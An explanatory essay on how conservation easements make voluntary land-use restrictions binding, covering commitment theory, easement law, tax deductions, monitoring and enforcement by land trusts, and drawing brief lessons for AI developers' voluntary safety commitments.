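# Enforcing Voluntary Private Restrictions on Shared Resources: Lessons from Conservation Easements for AI Developers

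## What separates a commitment from a promise?

A voluntary private restriction is a limit that a person or firm accepts, without legal compulsion, on the use of something it controls or draws on. For example, landowners give up the right to build on their fields, fishers agree to catch less than they could, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish rules about which safeguards their systems must have before release. Other people come to depend on this restraint, and the party that accepted it may later find it far more burdensome than expected.

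The conservation easement is a restriction of this kind that courts and researchers have had decades to study. It is a recorded property right that limits what present and future owners may do with a piece of land, and its holder is either a public body or a land trust (a nonprofit that acquires and looks after land or easements). American landowners have used easements on a large scale for about fifty years, long enough for some of the land to change hands and some of the restrictions to become expensive. AI developers' promises are much newer, but they raise the same question of what makes a restriction hold once the party that accepted it no longer wants it.

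### A farmer who promises not to build

Suppose a farmer owns 200 acres at the edge of a growing town and tells her neighbors that she will never build houses there. She is the maker of the restriction, the party that accepts it. The neighbors, who enjoy the open view, are its beneficiaries. So far she has given up nothing. *The Illusion of Perpetuity and the Preservation of Privately Owned Lands* (Mahoney, 2004) describes an owner who goes on planting crops but keeps the option to build as "simply a farmer who may tomorrow become a developer". The restriction binds her only if someone else has the power to stop her from building, and voluntary restrictions differ mainly in who holds that power.

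If a landowner only announces at a town meeting that she intends to conserve her land, she has made a public pledge, which nobody can enforce in court. Barnett opens *A Consent Theory of Contract* with the point that a promise alone "creates no legal duty" and that some other factor has to accompany it before a court will act. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight commitments on AI safety, security and public trust that the White House secured from 15 companies. These also began as public pledges that nobody could enforce in court.

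A neighbor might instead pay the farmer $50,000 for the promise. That makes it a contract, and the neighbor can sue if she breaks it. But he can also release her from it, for a price, and the other neighbors have no say. If she sells the farm, an ordinary contract does not bind the buyer.

She could go further and give a land trust a conservation easement. The trust becomes the holder, the separate party that owns the right to enforce the restriction. The restriction now runs with the asset, meaning it binds whoever owns the farm next. The Utah Legislature (1985), for example, made easements enforceable against the successors of the person who granted them. *Entrenching Environmentalism* (Serkin, 2010) argues that dividing ownership this way can protect land better than giving a conservation group full ownership. A group that owns the whole property can sell it to a developer, but once the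 rights are split, the developer needs agreement from both the owner and the holder.

The last possibility is a pledge that a statute makes enforceable. A legislature could penalize any owner who registers a promise not to build and then breaks it, and have a public agency collect the penalty. The neighbors would then not need a willing land trust, but the legislature could later repeal the law. Serkin describes how Marlboro, Vermont, a town of fewer than a thousand people, planned to buy nearly six hundred acres at a defunct ski area, donate easements over the land to the Vermont Land Trust, and pay the trust for monitoring. An ordinance against building would have been cheaper, but a later town government could have repealed it.

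Property rights and statutes overlap, since state statutes created the conservation easement. The practical difference is who can undo the restriction.

A monitor also has to check the farm, and with easements this is usually the holder. Arkansas's code, as reprinted on the legal site PocketLaw, entitles the holder's representatives to enter the land at reasonable times to inspect it. If the holder does not enforce the easement, a backup enforcer may step in. In Tennessee, according to the text on PocketLaw, the attorney general can sue over newer easements if the holder no longer exists and no third party has a right to enforce them.

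Neighbors may have no standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. The Kansas Legislature (1992) allowed lawsuits by owners of an interest in the land, holders of the easement, people with a third-party right of enforcement and people authorized by some other law. Enjoying the view does not give a neighbor the right to sue under that law. Jay (2005), in *Third Party Enforcement of Conservation Easements*, finds that whether neighbors have standing varies from state to state.

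### Why a maker would want to bind itself

A credible commitment is a promise others can rely on because breaking it would leave the maker worse off than keeping it. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic account of the idea, and *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits his emphasis on commitment with redirecting game theory after 1960.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, notes that textbooks describe companies as having a "right" to be sued, though nobody wants a lawsuit. He explains that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", by which he means a promise the other side can count on. A company that could not be sued could not borrow, because no lender would believe that it would repay. Being open to lawsuits therefore helps a company borrow, and looks like a burden only after a dispute has begun.

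For the farmer, the most obvious reward is payment. Morriss (2023), in *Credible Commitments, Adaptability, & Conservation Easements*, attributes the growth of easements partly, and perhaps largely, to the tax benefits for donating them. Trust also matters. Marlboro's residents were asked to spend public money on a mountain, and Serkin supposes they might not have tried to buy it without some guarantee that it would stay undeveloped.

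Someone making a commitment may also want matching restraint from others. Suppose two farmers both prefer open land on both sides of the road, but each would gain most by building while the other does not. Neither will give up building first in exchange for a mere pledge. Schelling showed that two people in this position both lose unless they can trust each other or make enforceable promises. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) likewise treats such commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship. Schelling suggested dividing the bargain into pieces. The farmers could give up their building rights one field at a time, so that neither ever risks more than a single field on the other's good faith. With hundreds of farmers, free riding (benefiting from other people's restraint without restraining oneself) is much harder to stop.

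Schelling also saw how a commitment to a third party can fail. He imagined a buyer who bets an outsider $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller now has good reason to accept $16,000, but can also offer the outsider a modest sum to cancel the bet. A landowner can likewise offer a land trust money to release an easement. Schelling suggested making the commitment to an institution whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Land trusts have some incentive to refuse to renegotiate because, as Morriss explains, a trust that releases an easement to the landowner could endanger its tax exemption under current law.

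### When keeping the restriction pays

The argument so far fits in one line. A self-interested maker complies when

**C ≤ p × q × S + R**

Here C is the cost of complying, which for the farmer is the profit she gives up by not building. The chance that someone detects a breach is p, and q is the chance that a detected breach leads to enforcement. S is the sanction, and R covers the other losses she expects from a breach, such as damage to her reputation.

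Let C be $1 million, p 0.5, q 0.4 and R zero. Half of all breaches are discovered and two in five of those lead to a sanction, so she has a one in five chance of being sanctioned for a breach. The sanction must therefore be at least $1 million divided by 0.2, or $5 million, which is five times her profit.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this logic to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, in modern economics, to Gary Becker in 1968. They add that punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence because it makes compliance less worthwhile, which matters for anyone designing a monitor. If one in ten of the compliant farmers who come under suspicion had to pay the sanction anyway, the useful part of q would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, and the required sanction would rise to about $6.7 million. The calculation also assumes that the maker is indifferent to risk; a cautious farmer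 would comply at a lower sanction.

For a bare public pledge, S is zero, so everything depends on reputation, R. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* measured how the market value of firms changed after British financial regulators penalized them. The reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they appeared only where the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, not third parties. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo, who wrote the paper, concluded that penalties for wrongs against third parties should be much greater. Reputation may therefore do little to enforce most of the restrictions considered here, because their beneficiaries are often neither customers nor investors. The farmer's neighbors lost their view, for example, but her customers, the people who buy houses on the land, never had it. Reputation also works only if others can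 observe whether the pledge was kept, as Schelling pointed out.

If the town grows until the profit from building is $10 million, the farmer's incentives change even though the easement and her character have not. The expected sanction is still $1 million, so a breach leaves her $9 million better off. At the same odds of detection and enforcement, the sanction would have to be $50 million to restore compliance, which may well exceed everything she owns. Better monitoring alone would not be enough either, because even if detection and enforcement were certain, the original $5 million sanction would be $5 million less than the profit.

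A court order to tear the houses down, by contrast, takes away her profit, however large it has become, along with the money she spent on building. But it deters her only if a court is likely to issue it. If the chance is one in five, the risk of losing a $10 million profit and $5 million in building costs is an expected loss of only $3 million, so she builds. To survive a steep rise in C, a restriction therefore needs both a remedy that grows with the profit and a holder who is nearly certain to find the breach and act on it.

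The easement holder then comes under pressure instead, because a farmer who cannot profitably break the easement would pay up to $10 million for a release.

### The restriction that outlives its reasons

Compliance should not always be the goal, though the discussion so far has assumed it is. In Polinsky and Shavell's theory, the fine equals the harm divided by the chance of having to pay it, so that people go ahead when they gain more than others lose. If houses on the farm would cost the neighbors $3 million, a farmer who would gain $10 million by building them should, on this view, build. An easement stops her unless its holder or a court lets her build.

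Morriss illustrates the problem with three hypothetical cases, each set fifty years after the owner signed the easement. In South Dakota, an easement permits only ranching, but vat-grown beef has destroyed the market for cattle. In Montana, the owner and the land trust both want wind turbines and have agreed how to share the proceeds, but the easement forbids them. In Colorado, the wetlands that an easement protected have dried up, and the dairy farm around them is no longer profitable. Mahoney argues more generally that later generations will know more about ecology and may value different landscapes, and that nature itself will change. The Lincoln Institute, a land policy organization, describes a similar worry among common-law courts, which have for centuries distrusted letting the "dead hand" of past owners govern land.

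Thompson, in *The Trouble with Time*, answers Mahoney that easements make development less likely but still leave the final decision to future generations, with a land trust or the public having a say. McLaughlin (2005), in *Rethinking the Perpetual Nature of Conservation Easements*, proposes a bargain in which the donor's wishes govern only while the easement provides enough public benefit to justify enforcing it. Serkin, writing about towns, would in some cases let a later government end such a restriction by paying what the development rights were worth when the town gave them up, plus interest.

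Much of the disagreement depends on whether a restriction's purpose has lapsed or the owner is only more tempted to break it. A well-made restriction should give way in the Colorado case, where the thing worth protecting has gone. It should hold for the farmer with $10 million at stake, because the view is as good as ever and only the temptation has grown. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because an owner facing a large C has every reason to argue that the purpose has lapsed, and a holder who would share the proceeds, as in Montana, is a poor judge of whether it has. *Perpetual Trusts, Conservation Servitudes, and the Problem of the Future* warns that developers and holders may collude to end restrictions that still serve the public, and that holders may keep restrictions of marginal value. Someone must therefore have the power to adapt a restriction, and the maker will put pressure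 on whoever has it.

### Why begin with land

Land is the starting case because the roles are unusually distinct there. A farm under easement has a known owner, a separate easement holder and a public deed. Easements have also been through changes of owner, and Morriss cites research that most violations occur after the original grantor no longer owns the property.

A conservation easement is also an easy case. The owner cannot move the farm to a country where the easement has no force. Land changes slowly, so the two sides have years to notice that C is rising. A monitor can also inspect the land and would easily see a new house.

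AI differs on each count. A developer can copy a model and run it in another country. Model capabilities change within months. Outsiders often cannot tell what a developer has built or how the developer tested it unless they are given access. Competition can also raise C quickly. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, its rivals face market incentives to follow.

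## How does a conservation easement bind present and future landowners?

Lawyers often describe land ownership as a bundle of sticks, each of which is a right to use the land in some way or to keep others from using it. *Trading Green* (Helm, Parker and Shost, 2026) uses this analogy to explain easements, in which the owner gives up some sticks, generally forever, and keeps the rest.

The farmer at the edge of town starts with the whole bundle of rights. She may plow, live on the land, keep trespassers out, borrow against it, sell it and build whatever the zoning allows. Under the easement she gives up the rights to build houses and to divide the farm into lots. The land trust gains the right to stop anyone else from building houses there, but not the right to build them itself, so in effect nobody has that right any more.

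The farmer transfers the easement by signing a deed, as in a sale of land, and a qualified holder accepts it. The land trust usually then files the deed with the county land records office. Prospective buyers of the farm should find it in an ordinary title search, and the law generally treats buyers as knowing what is in the records whether or not they looked.

After that, the farmer can pass on only the rights she still owns. If her daughter inherits the farm and later sells it to a developer, neither of them gets the right to build houses, whether or not they agreed to the restriction.

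An easement does not bind those whose claims on the land came before it. If a bank lent against a farm in 2010, the farmer signed an easement in 2020 and the bank foreclosed in 2030, the bank could sell the land free of the easement, because the farmer could not give away rights she had already pledged to the bank. Federal tax rules therefore allow a deduction for the easement only if the lender agrees to rank its claim behind it.

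In practice, recorded easements can also be hard to find. Dyckman, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking conservation easements’ assessed land use designations*, collected 2,823 easement documents from twelve counties in six states. They struggled to find easements that county offices had filed simply as deeds, and they warn that recording problems may have kept others out of their data. A misfiled easement may still be valid, but a buyer who never saw it is more likely to violate it and then contest it in court.

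### The problem of a holder with no land nearby

For most of American history, a court might have refused to enforce the farmer's easement. Judges disliked private limits on land use because they thought these made land harder to sell and develop, as McLaughlin (2022) explains in *Enforcing Conservation Easements*. They were more willing to enforce a restriction that served a neighboring property. If the farmer promised a neighbor not to block the light to the neighbor's windows, the benefit belonged to the neighbor's house and passed to whoever bought it.

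A land trust that owns no land nearby holds its restriction "in gross", which means that the benefit belongs to a person or organization rather than to a piece of land. Under the common law, the judge-made rules that American states inherited from England, the original holder generally could not transfer such a restriction or leave it to an heir. An easement meant to be permanent would therefore have lasted only as long as its first holder.

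Judges were wary of restrictions held by someone who owned no land nearby, partly because the holder could be hard to find later. A neighbor's land is still next door after fifty years, but a distant holder may have moved, died or dissolved, leaving the owner with nobody to ask for a release. Judges also doubted that a distant holder had much of an interest to protect. The first concern was sensible, and the same problem still arises whenever a land trust closes.

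A second obstacle was that the common law recognized only four easements that let a holder object to what owners did on their own land. These protected the flow of air, light, and water in artificial streams, and the physical support of buildings or land, but not wildlife habitat or open views. A cautious land trust could deal with part of the problem by acquiring a small plot beside the restricted land, so that there was a neighboring property to benefit, but an easement for habitat or views still fell outside the four recognized types.

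State legislatures gradually removed both obstacles. According to *What Is a Conservation Easement?*, many states still had no statute on the subject in the 1970s, and existing statutes varied widely. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, finished the Uniform Conservation Easement Act in 1981.

The Act's central provision lists old objections that no longer defeat an easement. An easement is valid even if it benefits no neighboring land, even if the holder can assign it to another holder, and even if the common law never recognized that type of restriction. It may impose duties, such as maintaining a historic building, as well as prohibitions. In *The Uniform Conservation Easement Act*, Burnett (2013), a member of the drafting committee, describes the Act as having the relatively narrow purpose of removing the common-law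 obstacles. He thinks it has done so very successfully, but that its simplicity could become a weakness, depending on how courts interpret it. All fifty states and the District of Columbia now have some statute of this kind, and by McLaughlin's count just over half the states have adopted a version of the Uniform Act.

In return, legislatures required that the easement serve a purpose that benefits the public and, generally, that its holder be a government body or a charity. The farmer therefore cannot create a conservation easement by giving her brother a veto over building. North Carolina, New Hampshire and Rhode Island also allow, or seem to allow, for-profit companies whose purposes include conservation to hold easements, and California and Oregon allow certain Native American tribes to do so. In effect, the public purpose now shows that the holder has a legitimate reason to interfere,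 as owning neighboring land used to.

The statutes left open how to treat easements signed before they passed. The owners of a historic farm in Virginia signed one in 1973, fifteen years before the state passed its version of the Uniform Act. A man who bought the property in 2002 and wanted to alter the house argued that the easement had been void from the start because it was in gross. The Supreme Court of Virginia rejected his argument in *United States v. Blackman* (2005), so the easement bound him even though he had no part in making it.

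### What the deed contains

A conservation easement binds later owners who had no part in negotiating it, so the deed has to make clear to them what they may and may not do. Most deeds address similar topics, although the parties negotiate the details case by case.

A deed normally states its purposes near the beginning, such as keeping the land available for farming or protecting a wood as habitat. These purposes matter most when someone proposes a use that nobody foresaw. If the farmer's grandson wants to cover a field with solar panels and the deed doesn't mention them, the parties will ask whether the panels are consistent with farming.

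The easement next lists the prohibited uses. Helm and colleagues give subdivision, development, strip mining and billboards as typical examples. The owner then reserves certain rights. The farmer might keep the right to put up barns, cut firewood, replace her house if it burns down, and build one more house for her daughter on a marked two-acre site.

The rights a landowner reserves can change what an easement achieves. Dyckman and colleagues point out that the United States has no uniform standards for the uses allowed on eased land. They cite research on 269 easements in six states, which found that those granted after 2000 allowed more building, timber cutting and grazing, or reserved the right to expand such uses later. They also cite a study of 119 easements held by The Nature Conservancy, a large national land trust, almost half of which covered working landscapes. Allowing such uses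 is not improper, since an easement meant to keep a ranch in business has to allow ranching. But because the terms vary, people can't tell much about what an owner can do from the fact that a property is under easement.

The deed also gives the holder the power to enforce these terms. If a donor keeps rights that could damage the land's conservation value, federal tax rules require the donor to notify the holder before using them. The holder must also be able to enter the property at reasonable times to inspect it, and to enforce the restriction through legal proceedings, including by requiring the owner to restore the land. A well-drafted deed adds practical terms, such as how long an owner has to correct a breach after receiving notice and who pays the legal fees.

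An easement is hard to enforce if the parties cannot agree on what the land looked like at the start. The baseline report is meant to settle such disputes by recording the property's condition on the day the easement began. It typically contains maps, aerial and ground photographs, a list of buildings and roads, and a description of the vegetation. Under the tax rules, a donor who reserves potentially harmful rights must supply this record before making the gift, and both the donor and the holder must sign a statement that it is accurate. Suppose the farmer's baseline shows a farmhouse, two barns and a gravel track. If a later owner has three barns and a paved road and insists they were always there, the trust can produce the photographs and the farmer's signed statement.

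Careful wording matters more because some courts have read easements narrowly. In *Wetlands America Trust v. White Cloud Nine Ventures* (2016), the Supreme Court of Virginia applied the common-law rule that judges should interpret restrictive covenants strictly, in favor of the free use of property. The dissenting judges thought the rule should not apply to an easement created for the public's benefit, and the state legislature later passed a statute adopting their view. McLaughlin argues that such a rule encourages owners to test the limits of an easement and discourages holders from suing, which seems right. Land trusts in other states cannot count on their legislatures to pass such a statute, so they have good reason to define "farm building" in the deed.

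### Why an owner signs

Some owners want their land to stay as it is. The Manchester Times' *Tennessee landowners, conservation groups protected thousands of acres in 2025* describes the Elrods, who own a cabin surrounded by forest on roughly 42 acres above a river. They restricted the land knowing the easement would outlast their ownership, and Dan Elrod called it a rare chance to "do something that's permanent". An owner like this gives up little by granting an easement, at least while he is alive, because he did not plan to build anyway.

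Other owners sell their easements. Governments at every level buy them or help land trusts buy them. NRCS's *ACEP-ALE News Flashes* (2025), a newsletter from the US Department of Agriculture's conservation service, reports that the agency and its partners have completed more than 24,500 agricultural easements covering more than 5.6 million acres since 1990. An owner can also sell an easement for less than it is worth and treat the difference as a gift.

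However, most easements are gifts. Helm and colleagues estimate that owners donated about 80 percent of the acreage. Federal tax law rewards donors with a deduction. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, traces it to 1964, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) first allowed a deduction for easements given to the United States over land beside federal highways. Congress has provided tax benefits for donors since 1976 and expanded them substantially in 1997 and 2006.

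To earn a federal deduction under the current section 170(h) of the tax code, the donor must give a permanent restriction on the use of the land to a qualified government body or charity, and the gift must serve a conservation purpose that is itself protected in perpetuity. The accepted purposes include public recreation, wildlife habitat, certain open space such as scenic land and farmland, and historic preservation. A 30-year easement earns no deduction, however strict it is, which is much of the reason American easements last forever. Some states require permanence, but the Uniform Act only makes it the default, and the parties can agree on a shorter term if they give up the federal deduction.

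To value the gift, an appraiser estimates what the land is worth with and without the restriction. Say the farm would sell for $1,000,000 to a buyer who could develop it and for $600,000 to one who could only farm it. The easement is then worth

**$1,000,000 − $600,000 = $400,000**

The farmer may deduct the $400,000 from her taxable income, so she gets back only part of it through lower taxes. Most donors can deduct up to half of their income each year and carry the rest forward for up to fifteen years. The usual limits for gifts of appreciated property are lower, at 30 percent of income and five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tax Deduction for Conservation Easement Contributions*. With an income of $200,000, she could deduct $100,000 a year and use up the deduction in four years. If every deducted dollar saved her 22 cents in tax, she would save $88,000, and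 the easement would still cost her $312,000.

A deduction is also worth more to people with higher incomes. Helm and colleagues modeled a $700,000 easement donated in 2025 in Wyoming, which has no state income tax. A donor earning $25,000 would save nothing in the first year, while one earning $750,000 would save $180,126. So for a farmer with a lot of land and a small income, the tax benefit may be a weak reason to sign.

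Both the "before" and "after" values can be wrong. If zoning already rules out a housing development, the land might be worth only $650,000 before the easement, and the gift would be worth $50,000. The IRS's *Conservation easements* states that a taxpayer "cannot donate rights they do not have". The rules also subtract any gain to the donor's other property, so if the farmer owns a house across the road that becomes worth $60,000 more because the view is now protected, her deduction falls to $340,000. The "before" value is a guess about a development that will never happen, and tax shelter promoters have exploited this by paying for inflated appraisals.

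### How much land is under easement

Conservation easements cover about 38 million acres, roughly the area of the state of Georgia, according to the best recent estimate. Helm and colleagues took that figure from the National Conservation Easement Database for their February 2026 paper. McLaughlin cited an estimate of more than 40 million acres in 2022. Nobody has a complete count, because reporting to the database was voluntary for land trusts and agencies, and its managers stopped actively updating it in January 2025 when funding ran out. The lower recent figure therefore does not mean that land has come out of easements since 2022.

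The number of easements is even less certain. In 2018 the database held more than 130,000 easements on 24.7 million acres, an average of about 190 acres each. If that average has stayed the same, 38 million acres would mean around 200,000 easements, but this is a rough extrapolation.

Conservation easements are unevenly spread. *Conservation Easements on Private Land* (Zhao and Gammans, 2026), which examines only federal easements, finds that they cover more than 7 percent of privately owned land in North and South Dakota. Most are perpetual, and the paper connects this concentration to recent interest in limiting how long easements can last. When enough farms have permanent restrictions, their neighbors start to treat them as public policy rather than private choices.

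### Covenants in England and New Zealand

English law had the same difficulty with holders who owned no neighboring land, and took longer to resolve it. From 1848 its courts would enforce some restrictive covenants against later owners, but they came to require the person enforcing a covenant to own land that benefited from it. Parliament made exceptions for particular bodies, such as the National Trust, but did not create a general solution until the Environment Act 2021, which introduced the conservation covenant.

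Like an American easement, an English conservation covenant is an agreement between a landowner and a separate body that the parties register and that binds later owners. But the government has more control over covenants. A minister must approve each organization that wants to hold them, while American land trusts need no comparable license. The minister also takes over as custodian if a holder loses its approval and no replacement is in place. Owners and holders can ask a specialist tribunal to change or discharge a covenant. The English system protects better against holders disappearing, but it makes the restriction depend more on the government of the day.

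In New Zealand, a 1977 statute set up the Queen Elizabeth II National Trust, which holds open space covenants. These normally last forever and are recorded on the land's title. Owners typically get help with fencing and surveying costs instead of a large income tax deduction. This suggests that some owners will accept a perpetual restriction without a subsidy as large as the American one, although those who do probably already wanted to protect their land.

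### What holds the later owner

Suppose a man buys the farm from the daughter for $600,000. He would be $400,000 richer if the easement disappeared, and he never promised to honor it.

A landowner cannot end a conservation easement alone, because someone else has the right to enforce it. Under the American doctrine of merger, an easement ends when the same party owns both the easement and the land. In 2022 the Alabama Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to hold that an entity could not establish and hold a conservation easement on its own property. McLaughlin objects to applying merger to conservation easements because it offers a way around the strict limits on ending them.

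A buyer cannot plead ignorance of the easement as long as the deed is in the public records where a search would find it. He also cannot argue that the restriction applied to some other farm, because the deed identifies the land by its boundaries. Renaming the property or transferring it to a company does not change which land is restricted.

The later buyer also has little reason to feel cheated. The farmer received her money or tax deduction when she signed, and he paid a price that already reflected the lost right to build. But the upfront payment gives nobody leverage over him now. Someone who paid the owner each year not to build could stop paying if he started, whereas an easement prevents construction only if the land trust notices and acts.

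## How are easement violations found, and what happens then?

The man who bought the farm for $600,000 now wants a second house on it. One February his contractor cuts a track through the wood behind the barns and pours a foundation at the far end, out of sight of the road. The easement forbids the house, but the land trust does not know about it yet.

A trust should monitor every easement at least once per calendar year under the Land Trust Alliance's *Practice 11C* (2018), part of the national association's standards for its members. Visits can therefore be almost two years apart. A trust that visited the farm in January and returned in December of the following year would have kept to the schedule, but by then the foundation would have been there for 22 months.

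### The annual visit

The Land Trust Alliance's *Stewardship*, a compilation of guidance for its members, describes what a good visit involves. The monitor first reads the easement, the baseline report and the reports of earlier visits, and tells the owner when she is coming. On the land, she looks for changes that matter under the deed, which on this farm would include new buildings, new roads and the flagging tape surveyors use to mark lots. She notes on a map where she took each photograph so that next year's monitor can stand in the same place.

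Owners often join the inspection, which helps the two sides stay on good terms. But an owner who leads the tour can steer monitors away from the wood, so the Alliance suggests that they meet such an owner before or after the inspection instead.

Some trusts monitor their easements poorly. According to the Land Trust Alliance's *2025 Trends Briefing* (2025), some new staff inspect properties with a generic list of restrictions instead of reading the easement. One understaffed trust missed several extra houses. It also assumed, without checking, that an owner who had cleared vegetation was farming as the easement allowed.

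After the visit the monitor writes a report with her name, the date, the condition of the land and any sign of a violation. The Land Trust Accreditation Commission's *Stewardship*, which sets out the requirements for accreditation, gives her three months to finish it. The deadline is meant to help make the report admissible in court. Courts generally exclude written statements made outside court as hearsay, but they make an exception for business records made at or near the time of the events, so a report written from memory a year later might not qualify. From 2027 accredited trusts must also keep with the report any photographs they rely on, or note where the photographs are. Gathering Waters' *Land Trust Accreditation 2026 Updates* (2026) explains that this should help trusts use their records as evidence when they defend an easement in court.

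### What a satellite image can replace

Under the Land Trust Accreditation Commission's rules, a trust must visit each property in person at least once every five years. In the other years, it can use aerial photographs or satellite images instead, as long as the method is good enough to reveal violations on that particular property.

The Land Trust Accreditation Commission recently tightened its timing rule. From 2027, a trust should review an image in the same calendar year it was taken (*Your news update*, 2026). A trust that examines a March 2026 image in August 2026 meets the rule and still has four months to visit the land if the image is too poor to use. If it instead examines a March 2025 image in March 2026, it has missed its 2025 monitoring.

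Overhead images are well suited to monitoring large or remote properties. The Society for the Protection of New Hampshire Forests, which holds more than 500 easements, buys new aerial photographs each year and lays the easement boundaries over them to look for changes. The Minnesota Land Trust tells landowners in *Conservation Stewardship* that it uses images collected by others, so it can monitor remotely only in years when good ones are available.

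Satellite images would probably show the track and the foundation on the farm, unless trees hid them, but not that the owner had turned a barn loft into an apartment. The Land Trust Alliance therefore warns trusts not to rely on satellite images alone. People on foot also miss things. In one of the Alliance's examples, a very experienced stewardship director learned of a neighbor's extensive encroachment only after two years, because it was in a spot that staff had trouble reaching and had not been checking.

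### From a foundation to a court order

Suppose the monitor finds the foundation. She photographs and measures it but does not yet call it a violation. The Land Trust Alliance recommends asking the owner about the physical facts, for example by mentioning that some trees have come down and waiting for his answer. If he asks whether everything is fine, she should say she will check the easement, since he could later treat a casual "yes" as the trust's approval.

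The trust compares her photographs with the baseline report, which shows no track or foundation in the wood. It must also check which rights the owner still has. If the farmer reserved the right to build one more house on a marked two-acre site, and the foundation is inside that site, the owner may not have violated the easement. But if the farmer's daughter already used that right twenty years ago, the foundation is a violation. This is why the Alliance tells trusts to keep a permanent record of every approval they give and every significant right an owner uses.

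The trust then consults a lawyer and rates the violation, usually as minor, moderate or major, according to the damage to the land. It also counts an honest misreading of the deed, or its own failure to answer a question, in the owner's favor, and a history of violations against him. The trust tells the owner that he has violated the easement only after completing these steps. For a serious breach, the Alliance recommends a meeting on the land itself.

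Most trusts want to settle the matter there. The owner might agree to break up the concrete, close the track and replant the trees, and the trust would return to confirm that he had done so. Sometimes a trust lets a forbidden structure stay in exchange for extra land under the easement, which requires amending the deed and adding new photographs to the baseline file.

If the owner stalls, the Land Trust Alliance advises the trust to respond more firmly after no more than three friendly requests. It gives the example of a trust that spends three years reminding an owner to remove a pile of tires, which teaches him, and perhaps other owners, not to take the trust seriously. Delay is also a legal risk, because a court may decide that the trust waived its right to object by ignoring the violation.

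The last resort is a lawsuit. The trust would ask a judge for an injunction, an order that makes the owner stop building and, if the trust wins, restore the land. A case in Rissman and Butsic (2010), *Land trust defense and enforcement of conserved areas*, shows why speed matters. A land trust owned 2,000 acres of forest but not the minerals beneath them, and companies had begun buying mineral rights so they could take building stone. The trust's steward checked the land every Thursday. One Friday a friend told him that someone had applied for a permit nearby and that workers were moving rocks, and the trust's lawyer filed for an injunction the same day. The trust eventually let the company take rock from ten acres, which the company had to restore, in exchange for the mineral rights to 700 acres. The weekly checks had missed the start of the work, and the trust found out in time because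 a local friend told the steward.

### Who checks the land trusts

The main outside check on this work is accreditation, a voluntary certificate from the Land Trust Accreditation Commission, which the Alliance set up in 2006 as an independent program. A trust can apply once it is two years old and has acquired land or easements at least twice. According to the Commission's *Accreditation Requirements Manual* (2026), reviewers examine a sample of the trust's work and can require it to correct problems before they approve it. They would object, for instance, to a policy of ignoring major violations by any owner who paid the trust. Accreditation lasts five years, or seven from the third renewal onward.

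The Commission also requires accredited trusts to set aside at least $3,500 in stewardship funds for each easement, plus a separate reserve for legal defense. If a trust invested the $3,500 and spent 4 percent of it a year, it would have $140 for the annual visit, which is enough for a few hours' work on a nearby farm but not for a dispute.

More than 480 trusts are accredited, and the Land Trust Accreditation Commission says they hold 84 percent of all land trusts' land and easements. Roughly half of the Alliance's 950 or so members lack accreditation, but most of those must be small. The Commission reviews paperwork. It can establish that a trust visited a farm and wrote a report on time, but it does not inspect the farm to see whether the monitor overlooked a house. The public can also comment on accredited trusts, and most substantive comments concern enforcement or an apparent lack of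 it.

### What holders report

The Land Trust Alliance's *Saving Land, Winter 2000 (Vol. 19 No. 1)* (2000) summarized an early national survey, which found that few easement violations had led to litigation but urged trusts to prepare for more. The same issue described a San Francisco Bay Area study in which monitoring, baseline reports and endowments varied dramatically among easement holders. Some holders that reported no problems may therefore not have monitored their easements closely.

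Rissman and Butsic published the first national figures on what these disputes cost and how they end. They used a telephone survey from the summer of 2008 of 311 randomly selected Alliance members, of whom 205 responded. Ninety-seven of the responding trusts, or 47 percent, had faced at least one legal challenge or violation. Seventeen of the 97 had won in court at least once, but 26, or 27 percent, would have considered legal action in at least one case if they had had more money.

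Expensive cases were much rarer. Only 23 trusts, 11 percent of those surveyed, had faced a case that cost them more than $5,000 in legal fees and other outside expenses. They reported 43 such cases, which cost an average of $37,700 each. A few very expensive disputes, including one that cost more than $400,000, raised that average. The median was $14,500 for disputes over easements and $25,300 for disputes over land the trusts owned outright. These figures exclude staff time and free legal help, so the real costs were higher.

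Staff said they had won 14 of the major disputes, settled 21 and lost one, with 11 unresolved. This adds up to 47, four more than the number of cases, and the paper does not explain the difference. The counts are therefore approximate, but a difference of four cases would not change the main pattern that trusts usually settled and almost never lost. This may be partly because a trust short of money sues only when it expects to win.

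### An insurer that land trusts own

A single determined opponent could ruin a small land trust. Jay (2000), in *Land Trust Risk Management of Legal Defense and Enforcement of Conservation Easements*, considered insurance as one way for land trusts to share this risk. In 2011 the Land Trust Alliance formed Terrafirma, which the Alliance's *Safeguarding conservation* describes as a tax-exempt insurer owned entirely by its member trusts. Terrafirma opened in 2013 with $4 million in capital from foundations and more than 20,000 insured properties. The first-year premium was $60 for each easement or parcel, according to the Alliance's *New Conservation Liability Insurance Protects Millions of Acres in 46 States* (2013).

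Terrafirma pays the legal costs of a dispute up to $500,000, after the trust has paid the first $5,000. At the original price, a trust with 40 easements would have paid $2,400 a year. If a landowner fought a case that cost $100,000, the trust would pay $5,000 and Terrafirma the rest. Without insurance, the case would have used up more than a year and a half of the median trust's budget in Rissman and Butsic's survey. The Land Trust Accreditation Commission points out that filing a claim does not affect a trust's premium, so trusts have no reason to hold back claims to keep their premiums down.

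Terrafirma's insurance can also deter owners from violating an easement. A rich owner might hope to outspend a trust with two employees, but he is less likely to succeed if the trust can spend half a million dollars. If he decides not to build for that reason, Terrafirma never receives a claim, so its records cannot show how often this happens.

The insurer also makes trusts more likely to notice violations. The Connecticut Land Conservation Council's *Terrafirma* lists 13 conditions for joining, including a complete baseline report for every easement, annual monitoring, secure records and growing reserves for legal defense. A trust must notify Terrafirma at the first sign of a possible problem, but many wait too long. Terrafirma denies about 30 percent of the claims it reviews, and by August 2025 some 83 percent of its denials involved an unaddressed problem more than a few years old. The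 trust that missed the extra houses filed its claims two years late and had to pay for the litigation itself.

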